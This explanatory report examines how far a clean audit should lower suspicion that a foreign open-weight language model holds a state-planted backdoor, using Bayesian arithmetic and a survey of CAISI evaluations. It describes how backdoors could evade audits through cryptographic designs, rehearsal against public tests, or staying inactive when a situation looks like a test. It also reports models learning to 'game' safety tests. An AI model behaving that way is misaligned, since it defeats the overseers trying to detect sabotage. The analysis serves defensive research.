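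The victims may also have no saved prompts to replay. Many customers run open-weight models on their own computers, where no outside company keeps a record, and some delete prompts to save space or protect secrets. If 1,000 firings a day are spread over 1,000 companies, each company sees one odd result and has no reason to compare it with the others. A military network might keep good logs but share them with nobody. Srivastav and colleagues also found that hidden behaviour can appear in one run and not in the next, so a single replay may not reproduce it. A contractor that saved only the finished program could still find the missing length check, but it couldn't rerun the original request with its name removed.

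## How much a clean audit should lower suspicion

No audit can rule out every backdoor in a language model, but a clean result is still evidence that the model has none. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the audit was to catch a backdoor if the model had one. A clean result from an audit that would catch most of the backdoors a state might plausibly plant should lower suspicion a good deal.

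### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 2% chance that somebody has sabotaged a foreign model. If the model is sabotaged, the auditor puts the chances at 50% for a trigger that is a natural topic, 30% for a memorised phrase, 15% for direct edits to the weights, and 5% for a cryptographic backdoor that no efficient audit can find. The audit never flags a clean model.

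The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 10,000 models like this one, of which 200 have a backdoor.

| Kind of backdoor | Backdoored models | Chance of detection | Caught | Missed | Share of all missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural topic | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| Memorised phrase | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 37% |
| Direct edit | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 21 | 26% |
| Cryptographic design | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 12% |
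| All | 200 | 0.595 | 119 | 81 | 100% |

The audit passes 9,881 models, and 81 of them have a backdoor. A clean result therefore lowers the auditor's suspicion from 2% to 81/9,881, or about 0.8%.

The clean audit hardly changes the chance that the model contains a cryptographic backdoor, which goes from 10 in 10,000 to 10 in 9,881. These backdoors' share of the remaining risk has risen from 5% to 12% only because the audit has made the other kinds less likely. If the model does have a backdoor, the most likely trigger is now a memorised phrase.

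The same calculation works for any starting suspicion if it uses odds:

odds after a clean audit = odds before × m / (1 − f).

Here m is the share of backdoored models that the audit misses, and f is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. In the example m is 0.405 and f is zero, so a clean result cuts the odds of a backdoor by about 60%. An auditor who started with a suspicion of 20% would end at about 9%. False alarms make a clean result slightly weaker evidence. If the audit flagged one clean model in ten, a clean result would lower a suspicion of 2% to 0.91% instead of 0.82%.

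### When a clean result means nothing

A clean audit should not lower suspicion if backdoored models pass as often as clean ones. The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the share of cryptographic backdoors changes, the other three kinds stay in the same proportion to one another.

| Change to the example | Suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82% |
| No saboteur uses a cryptographic design | 0.76% |
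| Half of saboteurs use one | 1.4% |
| Nine in ten use one | 1.9% |
| All use one | 2% |
| Every detection chance is half as high | 1.4% |
| The chance of catching a memorised phrase rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.64% |

If cryptographic designs are as rare as the example assumes, they matter less than the audit's ordinary failures. Making the audit better at finding memorised phrases would then lower suspicion more than a guarantee that nobody uses such designs.

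But the saboteur chooses the design and may know what auditors can find. A saboteur who cared only about stealth would always use the cryptographic design, and a clean audit would then be no evidence against sabotage. The 5% is a guess about how often other needs outweigh stealth, such as a payload that requires judgement or a trigger that nobody has to deliver. The detection chance of zero is a worst case, since no proof of undetectability covers an ordinary language model.

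A second clean audit would lower suspicion to 0.44% if it had the same detection chances as the first and its misses were independent of the first audit's. If it used the same methods and missed the same backdoors, suspicion would stay at 0.82%. The only effect of the impossibility theorems in this example is to keep suspicion from falling below about 0.1%, because the ten cryptographic models would pass every audit, however many independent ones were run.

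### Nobody knows the real detection chances

The detection chances are the least well-supported numbers in the example. Doctors measure how often a test catches a disease by trying it on patients whose illness they have confirmed by other means. Auditors have no confirmed case of a state-planted backdoor to try their tests on, so researchers plant backdoors themselves and then look for them. Lamerton and Roger did this, as did Microsoft's researchers.

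The detection rates that researchers measure on their own backdoors apply to a state's backdoor only if it resembles theirs. Testing more of these backdoors would make the estimates more precise but no more relevant. The rates could overstate or understate the chance of finding a state's backdoor. A hurried state, for example, might do clumsier work than a research team that has read all the literature, which would make its backdoor easier to find.

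If the saboteur rehearses against published tests, though, the estimates can only be too high. *AI Integrity* (2026) rates nation states' technical capability as very high, says they have few budget constraints, and lists ways they might reach a model, including network intrusion and recruiting insiders. A state that works through its own developer needs neither of these, and can rehearse on the finished model for as long as it likes.

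If nine in ten saboteurs rehearse against every test in the audit until their backdoors pass, only the tenth faces the original chances of detection, and a clean result lowers suspicion from 2% to just 1.9%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because rehearsing can weaken a backdoor and saboteurs can't rehearse against tests invented after the release.

Auditors could keep their tests secret, but then outsiders can't check how well the tests work. Secrecy can matter even when nobody suspects sabotage. In spring 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmark results that DeepSeek reported, but on CAISI's own tests, some of them not public, it performed like one released eight months earlier. CAISI did not accuse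 DeepSeek of training for the public tests, and the gap could also arise because developers can choose to report the benchmarks that favor their models.

Models are also getting better at recognizing tests. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. American models do this too, so it isn't evidence of sabotage. But a saboteur could use this ability to build a backdoor that stays inactive whenever the situation looks like a test. Detection rates measured on older or smaller models, which were worse at recognizing tests, may therefore overstate how often audits would catch sabotage in newer ones.

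### Addressable, or simply to be assumed

In their position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, Kwon and colleagues are more hopeful than the cryptographers. They urge the field to make secret loyalties a research priority and name adversary nation states among those a model might secretly serve. They argue that public scrutiny and market pressure can deal with a loyalty that a developer admits to, but that a hidden one requires technical defences. They accept that people can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade black-box audits.

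They still call the problem tractable because a secret loyalty has to favour a specific principal, which gives a defender somewhere to start looking. Harmful aims that emerge from training by accident need not serve anyone in particular.

Goldwasser and colleagues called their 2022 theorems decisive negative results for current ways of holding an outside trainer accountable. They concluded that the risk "must be assumed".

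The two conclusions are compatible, because a risk that a user must assume can be of any size. The theorems explain why suspicion can't fall to zero, but they don't determine whether it should be 0.1% or 50%. Research of the kind Kwon and colleagues propose could reduce the part of the risk above the unavoidable minimum.

They differ more over how much an auditor can learn, and the hopeful view depends on the type of loyalty. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the position paper classifies loyalties partly by what activates them, from a narrow trigger defined by the attacker to the model's own ongoing judgment of whether the situation calls for action. A model that relies on its own judgment has to treat its principal differently from everybody else in many situations, so an auditor can compare its behaviour towards different names. But if the trigger is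 a random password, guessing the right principal doesn't tell the auditor what to type.

Calling the problem "addressable" is also partly a forecast. The proposed research includes building secretly loyal models for study and measuring how well existing defences work on them. Those measurements would replace some of the invented detection chances in the example, although they would still describe researchers' own backdoors. They would be more useful if the builders knew the defences in advance and tried to beat them, as a state would. Even then, the figures would soon be out of date. Goldwasser and colleagues warned that, without formal definitions and proofs, backdoor research can become a cat-and-mouse game in which rival groups announce ever stronger attacks and detectors.

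### What official evaluations have tested

The American government asked for a search of this kind in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan directed CAISI to work with national security agencies on the risks of adversaries' AI systems, "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior". CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese open-weight models have mostly measured other things.

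The first major evaluation covered three DeepSeek models. NIST, the standards agency that includes CAISI, summarises the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (2025). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals), compared with 8% for American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The summary lists no finding on whether the models contained a backdoor. MeriTalk, a news site, quoted CAISI's caution that its measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

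In December 2025 CAISI published results for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese, but only 7% in English. CAISI found this difference by asking the same questions in four languages. Testers who used only English would have missed most of the effect, even though nobody had hidden it.

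CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows what such a test covers. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so it had white-box access. It assessed the model's capabilities, security and safeguards, in each case by giving the model tasks and judging what it did. To test safeguards, it used 30 plainly malicious requests about cyberattacks, 30 public jailbreaks, and a set of sensitive questions about biology. It did not report searching the weights for a backdoor or looking for inputs that would trigger one.

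CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 only with 8-bit weights, because Z.ai itself seemed to serve that version. It checked that this compression, called quantisation, had not noticeably harmed the model's performance. The choice of file could matter more for sabotage than for performance, since quantisation has broken some backdoors made by editing weights directly. An audit of the 8-bit file might therefore miss a backdoor that works only at full precision.

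The security tests measured resistance to *agent hijacking*, which CAISI defines as an attack that hides malicious instructions in data an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2, while agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model had been 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. Both results concern outsiders who exploit a weakness in the model. A saboteur's trigger could also arrive in an email, but a model that ignores every known attack may still respond to a trigger that only its developer knows.

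Later assessments have concentrated on hacking ability. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly studied Kimi K3 in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In September 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). A model that is good at writing attacks could do more damage if it were sabotaged, but its skill is not evidence that anybody sabotaged it.

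An evaluation that never looks for triggers has almost no chance of detecting most kinds of backdoor, so a good result should leave the 2% in the example almost unchanged. The tests for party narratives are a partial exception, since they cover topics that a politically minded saboteur might choose. But CAISI scored what the models said about those topics, which would not have revealed a missing length check in a contractor's program.

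Officials may have evidence that the public lacks. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee received classified briefings during their investigation, and their November 2026 report has a classified annex. Outsiders can't treat the absence of a public finding as a clean audit, because they don't know how hard the agencies have looked.
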